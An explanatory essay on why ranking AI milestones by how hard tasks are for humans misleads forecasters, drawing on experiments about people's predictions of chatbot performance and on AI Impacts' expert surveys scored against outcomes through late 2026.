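# Human task difficulty as a misleading guide to what AI finds difficult

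## What does it mean to rank AI milestones by human difficulty?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often list milestones. A milestone is a specific task, such as winning a medal at a mathematics olympiad or folding a basket of washing, for which people can predict when a machine will first succeed and later record when one did. A list needs some order, and one obvious choice is to rank the tasks by how hard they are for people, with household chores near the start and the work of great mathematicians near the end.

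AI's achievements in 2026 came in a different order. In November, Anthropic's AI models, run by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A day later, the volunteers behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared both the statement and the proof correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematics writer Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI had now overtaken people in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours. Yet in October, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University had written in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot could reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing the shirts.

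### The intuition and its two errors

Someone who ranks AI milestones by human difficulty orders tasks by how much effort they take people, from recognising a face to settling a famous conjecture. They then place today's AI on that scale based on its recent successes and failures. The forecaster assumes AI can already do, or nearly do, everything below that point, and expects it to master the harder tasks in order.

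Difficulty projection is the habit of expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard, and easy what people find easy. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists it among four fallacies in thinking about AI, under the label "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard". *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls it Human Projection and models it formally. In the model, a person watches an agent, human or machine, pass or fail at tasks. The person believes that the chance of a pass rises with the agent's ability, which can't be observed directly, and falls with the difficulty of the task. Passing a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. The person projects by using a task's difficulty for humans even when the agent is an AI.

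Suppose, for illustration, that an able agent passes an easy task 95% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while a weak agent passes them 80% and 5% of the time. An observer who initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be able or weak should, after seeing it pass the hard task, raise the probability that it is able to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%. A pass on the easy task should raise it only to 54%. A failure should lower it to 20% if the task was easy and 34% if it was hard. Examiners use models of this kind, known as item response theory, to score people on standardised tests. The same arithmetic applies to an AI only if the tasks the observer considers easy and hard are also easy and hard for the AI.

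The model also requires a single line of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux note that it implies all agents find the same tasks harder, and that the better of two agents is better at everything. Among people, one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar ones, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. People seem to expect the same of machines. In the experiments in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. The columnist Munchau (2026) makes this type of inference in the title *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*: AI has reached a very high point on the line, so it must be able to do an ordinary job, which lies lower.

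If the order of difficulty for AI differs from the human one, the forecaster will predict dates that are too late for tasks that are hard for people but less hard for AI, and too early for tasks that are easy for people but harder for AI.

In mathematics, some people expected AI milestones to arrive later than they did. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalled how academic colleagues talked about AI risk twenty years earlier. Even the sceptics would have agreed that many warning signs had to precede any machine takeover, and they would have named AI solving the Millennium Problems as one of them. These are seven famous questions, including the Riemann Hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. "*That* will be the time to panic", they would have said. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic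 parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner companion asked, the evening before the proof appeared, whether it was still several years away. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that forecasters were still predicting 2035 the week before. These anecdotes show that people expected the proof too late, but they don't show why. Neither the dinner companion nor Yudkowsky's unnamed forecasters gave their reasons, and someone can make this mistake without ever having thought about how hard the problem is for humans.

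Andrew Ng's forecast, which was on the early side, came with its reasoning. Ng, who had founded Google's deep-learning team and was then running AI research at Baidu, told executives in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016) that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. The examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Ng added that such tasks are often part of a larger process, and that somebody still has to work out the connections. Even with that caveat, the rule uses human thinking time to predict what machines will soon do, and Mitchell objected that it vastly underestimates the complexity of unconscious perception. Mitchell's 2021 list of technologies that turned out much harder than many people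 expected includes self-driving cars and housekeeping robots.

Difficulty projection leads a forecaster to predict some milestones too late, such as proving theorems, and others too early, such as doing chores. A forecaster who only underestimates the speed of progress will predict every milestone too late, and one who only overestimates it will predict every milestone too early. Making both errors in the same set of forecasts requires a mistake about the order in which the milestones will arrive.

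### How hard is a task for a person?

"Hard for people" can mean several things, and the simplest to measure is the error rate. Dreyfuss and Raux paid people recruited online to answer 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test in mathematics and science, and defined each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. This measure depends on who takes the test, since most of the public may fail a problem that any engineer can solve. It is also uninformative for tasks that everyone fails or that almost everyone can do. Before November 2026, the error rate was 100% on the Riemann hypothesis and on every other open problem in mathematics, so it could not rank one above another. Error rates are similarly close to zero for both folding a towel and recognising a friend.

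Another measure is how long a task takes a person, which is the basis of Ng's rule. It can distinguish between tasks that everyone eventually gets right. A third measure is training, meaning the years of schooling or practice a person needs before attempting the task. By this measure, research mathematics is far harder than any laundry task.

These measures often rank tasks differently. Copying out a telephone directory takes days, but it requires no training beyond literacy and produces few errors per line. A good riddle takes a minute, but most people who hear it can't solve it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper requires only a primary school education, yet many adults would make a mistake. Two forecasters who both claim to rank tasks by human difficulty may therefore produce different lists, and one list may match the order of difficulty for AI better than the other.

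An observer can count all of these things. But when most people rank tasks without measuring anything, they probably rely on how difficult the tasks feel, which researchers can record by questionnaire. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a set of experiments on how people use AI for everyday tasks, used 24 tasks of twelve types, with easy and difficult versions. One task was writing a thank-you note to a birthday guest. The researchers timed the participants and asked them to rate their effort on a standard workload scale developed by NASA. When only acceptable answers were counted, participants reported more effort on the difficult version in every case and took longer over it in every case but one. For everyday tasks like these, then, how difficult a task feels is a fair proxy for how long it takes.

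It may be a poor stand-in across a wider range. Those tasks were all done with deliberate attention, whereas people have little sense of the work that goes into seeing, walking or grasping. Mitchell quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, held that everything of interest in cognition happens above a tenth of a second, roughly the time it takes to recognise one's mother. A forecaster who shares that view will rank recognition as the easiest task, because it feels effortless.

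### How hard is a task for a machine?

When a program from Google DeepMind beat a human champion at the board game Go in 2016, its makers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell replied, "Challenging for whom?" Go is challenging for people, but its difficulty for machines must be measured separately. In later lecture slides, Mitchell (2022) still listed how to assess a domain's difficulty for AI as an open question.

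The two usual measures of how hard a task is for AI are a given system's current error rate and the date on which any system first succeeded at the task. A later date means a harder task.

An error rate needs a description of the system it belongs to. Much of the evidence on AI comes from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A language model takes in text as tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, so a long word may arrive as two or three units instead of a row of letters. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model often runs inside a harness, which is software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, for instance by running a program the model has written.

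Any of these can change the error rate while the task stays the same. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong when it must answer at once may get it right when it can write out the carrying, and a harness with a calculator removes most of the problem. Average error rates also don't show which problems a model gets wrong, and a forecaster who ranks tasks needs to know that. Dreyfuss and Raux gave their 414 problems to ChatGPT 3.5, a language model that was already old when they revised the paper in 2025, without showing it any worked examples. It did better overall, getting 18% wrong against 33% for the average person, but it may not have failed on the same problems that people fail on.

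The date of a first success doesn't change, but it depends partly on whether anybody tried and how much money they spent, and a task that no machine has done yet can only be dated "later than today". Dates and error rates disagree most on tasks where a single success proves little. One correct proof settles a theorem for good, but a robot that folds one shirt may fail on the next. The robot maker Figure has already announced a robot that folds laundry, while Fung still counts folding as an open challenge because clothes vary so much in shape, size and material. Folding has therefore been achieved if judged by date of first success, but is still hard if judged by error rate. Fung would rather measure how long a robot can keep working before someone has to step in.

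The wording of a milestone decides which measure applies. "A robot folds a T-shirt on camera" and "a robot does a family's washing for a month without help" could easily be reached years apart, so a forecaster who means the first can look badly wrong to a reader who is thinking of the second.

### Comparing the two orders

Comparing human and AI difficulty rankings requires ranking the same tasks for both, under similar conditions. Researchers have not always done this. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) observed in *On the Perception of Difficulty* that studies of people working alongside AI had estimated difficulty for the person and for the AI independently, and they designed an experiment to make the two estimates comparable.

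With two orderings in hand, a single number can express how well they agree. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). Give each of n tasks a rank for human difficulty and a rank for machine difficulty, with 1 as the easiest. Let d be the difference between the two ranks of a task, and Σd² the sum of the squared differences. If no two tasks tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

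Here is an invented example with five tasks.

| Invented task | Human rank | Machine rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 32, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6.

The column of differences also shows the two errors. Suppose AI achieves one of these tasks each year, and a forecaster knows this but assumes they will come in the human order. The forecaster expects B in year 2 and D in year 4, but D comes in year 1, three years early, and B comes in year 5, three years late. The forecaster gets the date of every task wrong, but the errors add up to zero because the forecaster is exactly right about the average pace of progress.

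If ρ were 1, tasks would rank in the same order of difficulty for machines as for people, and a forecaster could predict the next milestone from a list of what people find hard. At 0, tasks that rank higher for people show no overall tendency to rank higher for machines, so the list would be about as useful as a shuffled one. At −1, the machine order is the reverse of the human order, and a forecaster who knew this could predict the sequence perfectly by reversing the list. The roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that adult reasoning is easier to give to computers than a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The popular reading of this remark, known as Moravec's paradox, implies that ρ is well below zero.

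Values in between are easier to understand by comparing tasks in pairs. Five tasks make ten pairs, and in the invented example the human order matches the machine's order in three of them (A before B, A before C, D before E) and is wrong in the other seven.

However, five tasks can be ordered in 120 ways, and 21 of those orders give a ρ of −0.6 or lower, so a result like this one would occur by chance more than one time in six. Ranks also leave out the time between milestones. ρ can equal 1 whether two milestones fall a week or thirty years apart, so a forecaster could order every milestone correctly and still get every date wrong. The value of ρ for the same set of tasks can also depend on whether each order is based on error rates, times or dates of first success.

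## Do people expect AI to find hard what they find hard?

People do expect AI to find hard what they find hard, at least when they know little about the system they are judging. The clearest evidence comes from Dreyfuss and Raux, who looked for this difficulty projection in a setting where it was bound to mislead. On their 414 school problems, ChatGPT 3.5 failed about a fifth of the time at every level of human difficulty, from the problems that almost everyone solves to those that four people in five get wrong. Someone who knew this would have predicted the same chance of success for every problem.

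### Predicting ChatGPT's results

In late 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT (or the person) had answered each one correctly. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. The researchers never mentioned difficulty, and they told the people judging ChatGPT nothing about human test-takers.

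Participants expected ChatGPT to do better than the average person at every level of difficulty, but also to do worse on problems that people find harder. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, compared with about 85% and 30% for a person. For each additional percentage point of people who fail a problem, the expected chance of success fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.67 points for a person.

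ChatGPT's shallower slope might mean that participants only half believed in a shared order of difficulty. The model allows for this:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

λ (lambda) is the degree of projection, from 0 for someone who ignores human difficulty to 1 for someone who relies on it completely. But a high opinion of ChatGPT's mathematics would also flatten the line, because an able agent's performance drops less on hard problems. To check, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who thought most highly of the human test-takers. Their slope for humans was 0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT, so a good part of the difference probably comes from people's belief that machines are good at mathematics.

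On average, participants expected ChatGPT to solve 80% of the problems, and it solved 82%. But they could hardly predict which problems it would solve. Their predictions explained 0.2% of the variation in its results.

The effect may have been stronger because participants had just worked on each problem, so its difficulty was fresh in their minds, and because only about a quarter of those judging ChatGPT had ever used an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the same problems to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and its success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each point of human difficulty. That is close to the slope people expected of ChatGPT, so the guess that was wrong about ChatGPT would have been roughly right about Bard, although human difficulty still explained only about 2% of the variation in Bard's results. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error in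 general, since human performance is a natural starting point for someone who has little other information.

### One failure, read in two ways

Projection also affects what people learn from an AI's mistakes. In the earlier example, the able agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while the weak agent passes 80% and 5%. An observer who thinks an agent is equally likely to be either one gives it a 27.5% chance of passing a hard task (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05). If the agent then fails an easy task, the probability that it is the able one falls to 20%, as before, and its chance of passing a hard task falls to 14% (0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05).

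Now suppose the agent is an AI whose success doesn't depend on how hard humans find a task. To keep the comparison fair, suppose the able version has a 72.5% chance of passing each task and the weak version 42.5%, the same as their average pass rates before. At first, the observer should give the AI a 57.5% chance of passing any task. After one failure, the probability that the AI is able is 0.275/(0.275 + 0.575), or 32%, and its chance of passing the next task is 52%.

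| | Human model | Success unrelated to human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the AI is able, at the start | 50% | 50% |
| After it fails an easy task | 20% | 32% |
| After it fails a hard task | 34% | 32% |
| Chance it passes a hard task, at the start | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| After it fails an easy task | 14% | 52% |
| After it fails a hard task | 21% | 52% |

If the right-hand column is true, an observer using the human model starts out 30 points too pessimistic about hard tasks. Accurately observing one failure on an easy task makes the observer's prediction worse, leaving it 38 points too pessimistic.

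In the experiment, participants first predicted ChatGPT's result on one hard problem. They then saw how it had done on a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people, and revised their prediction. Their revisions were consistent with expecting ChatGPT to find hard what people find hard. Based on the fitted slopes, a success on a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

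The effect was therefore weaker for failures, the case shown in the table. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalise directly between similar problems. The prediction was always about a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one could have seemed damning but less relevant to the prediction.

### Choosing whether to use the AI

A person who completely projects human difficulty onto AI will struggle to divide work sensibly between people and AI. If the AI beats people at the hard tasks, the person concludes that it is more able and so better at the easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that in their model such a person never settles on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best.

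The researchers tested the idea on 117 people, who assigned sixty problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and saw each result. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants had to choose who would do each kind. When the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if typed, 55% of participants made the best choice, giving it only the high-school problems, and 34% gave it both kinds. When they presented it as a black box, 73% made the best choice and 15% gave it both kinds.

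Most people, then, learned that the AI's strengths didn't follow the human order of difficulty, and a less human presentation seems to have helped, though the evidence for that is weaker. In an earlier version with 309 participants, the black box also reduced overuse but didn't lead more people to the best choice. Many of those participants had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, and the later version labelled the sets by school level.

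Dreyfuss and Raux also studied real users' conversations with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a staff-checked library, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Parents rated the two kinds of answer used in the study as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was more likely to give the first kind.

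In one experiment, 905 current or expectant parents saw three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and half saw bizarre ones. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the bizarre mistakes, and trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen bizarre mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen bizarre mistakes used it (about six people), compared with 3.3% of the others (about fifteen).

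This experiment shows that people judged an AI's errors by a human standard outside a mathematics test. However, they projected a human sense of which topics are alike, so the result supports the broader idea more than it supports difficulty projection itself.

### From one answer to another question

The ability model has a single scale, so any success or failure should change expectations about every other task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that people are more selective. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

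For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom didn't change their expectations about arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux think this is compatible with their model if people see ability in mathematics and physics as closely related, and ability in mathematics and literature as much less so. People would then have several scales of difficulty, one for each family of tasks.

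Other work suggests that people apply their impressions of an AI to a wider range of tasks when they deal with a single assistant. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes users who carried early impressions from one task to the next, as if forming a single opinion of the AI. Vafa and colleagues asked about unnamed models and showed one answer at a time, so participants had less reason to form such an opinion.

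Mistakes changed people's minds more than successes did. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey answers to predict when a belief would change. The average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. A right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. The researchers warn that such examples don't always hold.

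They then asked which language models people would use well, given how people generalise. One model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is better wherever the two differ. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics and get wrong answers on single-variable calculus. A user of the first model would give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

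Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's results. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best (0.569) under the assumption that users ask a model any question they think it is more likely than not to answer correctly. It scored worst (0.379) under the assumption that users require 99% confidence because a wrong answer would be very serious. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it will get wrong. People become more confident in a model that gets many things right, and some of that confidence extends to the questions it will get wrong.

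The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. They were calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using beliefs from the trained predictor rather than directly from people. The result shows how a more capable model could serve cautious users worse, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 served them much worse.

### When errors on easy tasks made little difference

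If people expect AI to find hard what they find hard, an AI that fails at easy tasks should lose more of their trust than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier et al., 2023) found this with three programs that sorted sentences into categories. All three made eight mistakes on thirty sentences, but participants judged the one that erred on easy sentences to be less accurate. A simpler explanation for this result is that participants may not have noticed the mistakes on difficult sentences, because they tended to agree with the program when they were unsure.

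*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Microsoft Research, which measured whether people would pay to use the AI. In it, 577 US adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. They were split into six groups, which saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A random price decided whether they got to use it, so they had no reason to bid less than the chance was worth to them.

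More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.161).

The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of about five cents. Their data can't rule out a difference of two or three cents, which is as much as participants took off for two additional errors. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt a large effect on use, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

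Several differences between the studies could account for the weaker result, including how much participants saw. In the test of updating, participants saw a single result and had to rely on some prior idea of what it meant. Those at Microsoft saw ten results, roughly in order of complexity, with all the errors at one end, so they could notice where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that use depends partly on how clearly people understand a tool's limits, whether or not those limits resemble human ones. For example, people trust a calculator with sums because they know what it does, even though it can't hold a conversation.

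The tasks also differed in their range of difficulty. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, sometimes with a fork, and most adults could probably draw any of them. In the mathematics study, under 10% of people failed the easy problems and over 75% failed the hard ones. Participants at Microsoft may not have thought failing at a three-box diagram was much more embarrassing than failing at a seven-box one.

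Bids are also a less direct measure than stated beliefs, because they depend on a person's attitude to risk and confidence in their own prompting. When Anthis and colleagues instead compared participants' expectations of AI before and after the experiment, errors on easy diagrams did make a significantly worse impression than errors on hard ones. Beliefs about speed may follow a different pattern. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that people overestimated how much time AI would save them, with no significant difference between easy and hard tasks.

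Experience with AI may also matter. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard tasks, while those who followed AI more closely did not. If this holds up, projection is strongest among people new to AI, who made up most of the sample in the 2023 mathematics study.

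It is unclear how far these findings apply to forecasters. The participants in all three main studies were members of the public, recruited online, who judged what an AI system could already do, not when a future system would manage something new. Experts have seen many more of AI's odd failures, which should make them less inclined to assume that AI finds hard what people find hard. But a forecaster has no results from the AI of ten years from now, and people seem to rely on human difficulty most when they have little other evidence.

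## Did expert forecasts follow the human order, and how did they fare?

AI researchers' forecasts followed the order of human difficulty for the tasks they thought furthest away, but much less for those they thought close. In a 2016 survey of 32 milestones, they placed folding laundry near the beginning, and research mathematics, a student mathematics contest and writing a bestselling novel near the end. Ten years later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but robots still couldn't fold clothes reliably. The researchers' overall order was still probably somewhat better than a random one, and much of the error in their dates came from misjudging how fast AI would improve.

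### What the researchers forecast

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run three large surveys of this kind, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report the first in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied.

Each respondent judged four randomly chosen tasks. Half estimated the number of years until each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The median answers for six of the tasks come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

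| Task | Years until an even chance | Date | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 2020 | 90% |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | about 2022 | 55% |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | 2026 | 50% |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 2046 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 | 2051 | 5% |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 2066 | 5% |

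Angry Birds is a video game in which the player knocks down towers of blocks with a catapult. The Putnam is a contest that even the best young mathematicians find difficult. The laundry robot had to be as good and as fast as the median clothing shop employee, and the Python task was to write code for standard methods such as quicksort, which sorts a list. The theorem milestone was the most demanding, because AI had to prove results worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously" and choose for itself which theorems to prove.

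These medians rest on few answers, since between 24 and 52 people judged each task and only about half of them gave a number of years. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents who gave years thought AI would have an even chance of folding laundry after five and a half years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 55% after ten. Grace (2017) noted that only four tasks were more than ten years away under both wordings: the novel, the Putnam, the theorems, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document.

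### Was it the human order?

Almost no one can do any of those four tasks, and the people who can have usually trained for years. The forecasts for whole occupations followed a similar pattern. The 2016 respondents predicted an even chance of automation within 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers.

The experts' shorter-term forecasts often departed from the human order. They expected AI to win the World Series of Poker within three years and beat the best players of the strategy game Starcraft within five. But they thought it would be eight years before AI could recognise a new kind of object after seeing one labelled picture, which a child can do, and ten before it could play an unfamiliar computer game as well as a beginner with ten minutes' practice.

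The questionnaire shows why they might have thought so. It included a reminder that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Machine-learning researchers knew that their systems could master a hard game with enough practice but struggled to learn anything from a handful of examples, and they based their forecasts for games and images on this machine order of difficulty.

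The experts had much less evidence about a task fifty years away. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments suggest that people rely on human difficulty when they lack other evidence. The experts' long-range forecasts fit that account but don't prove it, because AI Impacts didn't ask respondents how hard they thought each task was for people or why they chose their dates. Someone who ignored human difficulty and looked only at the programs of 2016 might also have put research mathematics last.

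### How the dates moved

The first sign of a shift came in late 2019, when a separate survey of machine-learning researchers found that the expected dates of several near-term milestones had moved closer since 2016 (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

AI Impacts repeated its survey questions in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents. Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the medians from the two surveys. The median forecast moved from 2066 to 2037 for the theorems, from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam, and from 2046 to 2032 for the bestseller. The forecast for Python programs hardly changed, moving from 2026 to 2025. Forecasts for the easy-sounding physical and game tasks moved later, from about 2022 to 2027 for laundry and from 2020 to 2024 for Angry Birds.

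The 2022 forecasts therefore followed the human order much less closely than the earlier ones. The experts now gave the same date for folding laundry and for matching the best Putnam entrants, which their predecessors had placed almost thirty years apart. They gave 2027, then five years away, for 16 of the 32 milestones, which looks more like a standard answer than 16 separate judgements.

The third survey took place in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, and had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025). In a single year, 21 of the 32 forecasts had moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. The published dates combine the two wordings by fitting a curve to each person's answers, so they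 don't match the simple medians above. By that method, the forecast for the theorems fell from 43 years away in 2016 to 22 years away in 2023, which moved the expected date from about 2059 to 2045.

AI Impacts also added seven new tasks, including installing the electrical wiring in a new house and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the experts expected AI to be able to do the wiring in 17 years, or about 2040, and to solve the mathematics problem in 27 years, or about 2050. These forecasts again follow the human order, since an electrician can learn to wire a house in a few years and most mathematicians never solve a famous open problem. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, three years after the survey. The proof may not count, because the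 survey required AI to solve the problem without further human input and a mathematician ran Anthropic's models. Even with a generous allowance for his help, the forecast was far too late.

The same respondents named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). None of these five categories covers building, repair or cleaning. The respondents may have favored their own profession, since most of them work in computing. Either way, many AI researchers in 2023 still thought that jobs requiring a lot of education would take longest to automate.

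### Two verdicts on the experts

When Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023, they looked very good. Six milestones had come earlier than the experts' median date, and six had come later or were overdue. The experts had expected AI to write good high-school history essays in 2023, and by Alexander's grading it did. Only Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't mastered, fell outside the range that the experts had thought 90% likely.

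The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones had come earlier than the experts expected and none later, and eight of those nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened when the experts answered. For instance, an AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median 2022 forecast for winning at poker was 2027. ChatGPT met five others about three months after the survey closed, when the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

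Alexander also compared the order in which the 2022 experts expected milestones to be reached with the actual order. The correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the method, which is little better than a random order would give. The task they expected soonest was Angry Birds. The comparison is a harsh test, because most of the milestones hadn't happened yet and half of the forecasts shared one date. The definition of feasibility adds another doubt, because a leading laboratory might have been able to build a superhuman Angry Birds player in 2022 but never tried.

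Alexander explains the difference between the two surveys by saying that experts place tasks at fixed distances from the present. In both years they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding ones five to ten years away and hard-sounding ones about fifty years away. The median slip in forecast dates between the surveys was three years, halfway between the six years expected if everyone had repeated the same distances and the zero expected if everyone had kept the same dates. On this account, the 2016 experts did well partly by luck, because AI happened to manage the medium-sounding tasks five to seven years later.

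This habit would make it easy for human difficulty to influence the forecasts. If experts sort tasks by how hard they sound, and judge that by how hard they would find the tasks, then the three distances would roughly follow the human order. Alexander doesn't test whether experts judge difficulty this way, though, and "hard-sounding" to a machine-learning researcher may mean hard for a neural network.

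A more favourable verdict on the order comes from Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, who scored the 2016 forecasts with the Brier score. This is a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. For N forecasts,

Brier score = Σ(p − o)² / N

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, so lower is better.

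Levermore rounded the experts' forecasts for early 2023 to 10%, 50% or 90%. That gave 24 milestones a 10% chance, seven a 50% chance and one, poker, a 90% chance. By Levermore's grading, ten had happened: six of the 24, three of the seven, and poker. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with an outcome of 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. The six that happened despite a 10% forecast each add (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the sum. The seven at 50% each add 0.25 whether or not they happened, and poker and the other eighteen at 10% each add 0.01. The sum is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21.

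Levermore tested the experts' pace by moving all their forecasts together. Multiplying the predicted time to every milestone by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.29. Levermore tested their order by randomly shuffling the forecasts among the milestones, which worsened the score to 0.31. This suggests the experts knew something about which tasks would come first.

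However, Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once, and that shuffle scored worse than average. The average score over every possible shuffle of the same rounded probabilities is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did. The 2016 order probably carried some information, but the evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 0.21 and 0.31 suggests.

Where the experts' forecasts were wrong, Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics.

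### Ten milestones in December 2026

Both verdicts date from 2023, before the most surprising results. The table below updates ten of the 2016 milestones. The dates for the first eight reached come from Alexander's grading. The table counts theorems as reached in November 2026, with the Riemann hypothesis. It counts laundry as unreached because Wai-keung Fung still described folding as an open challenge in October 2026.

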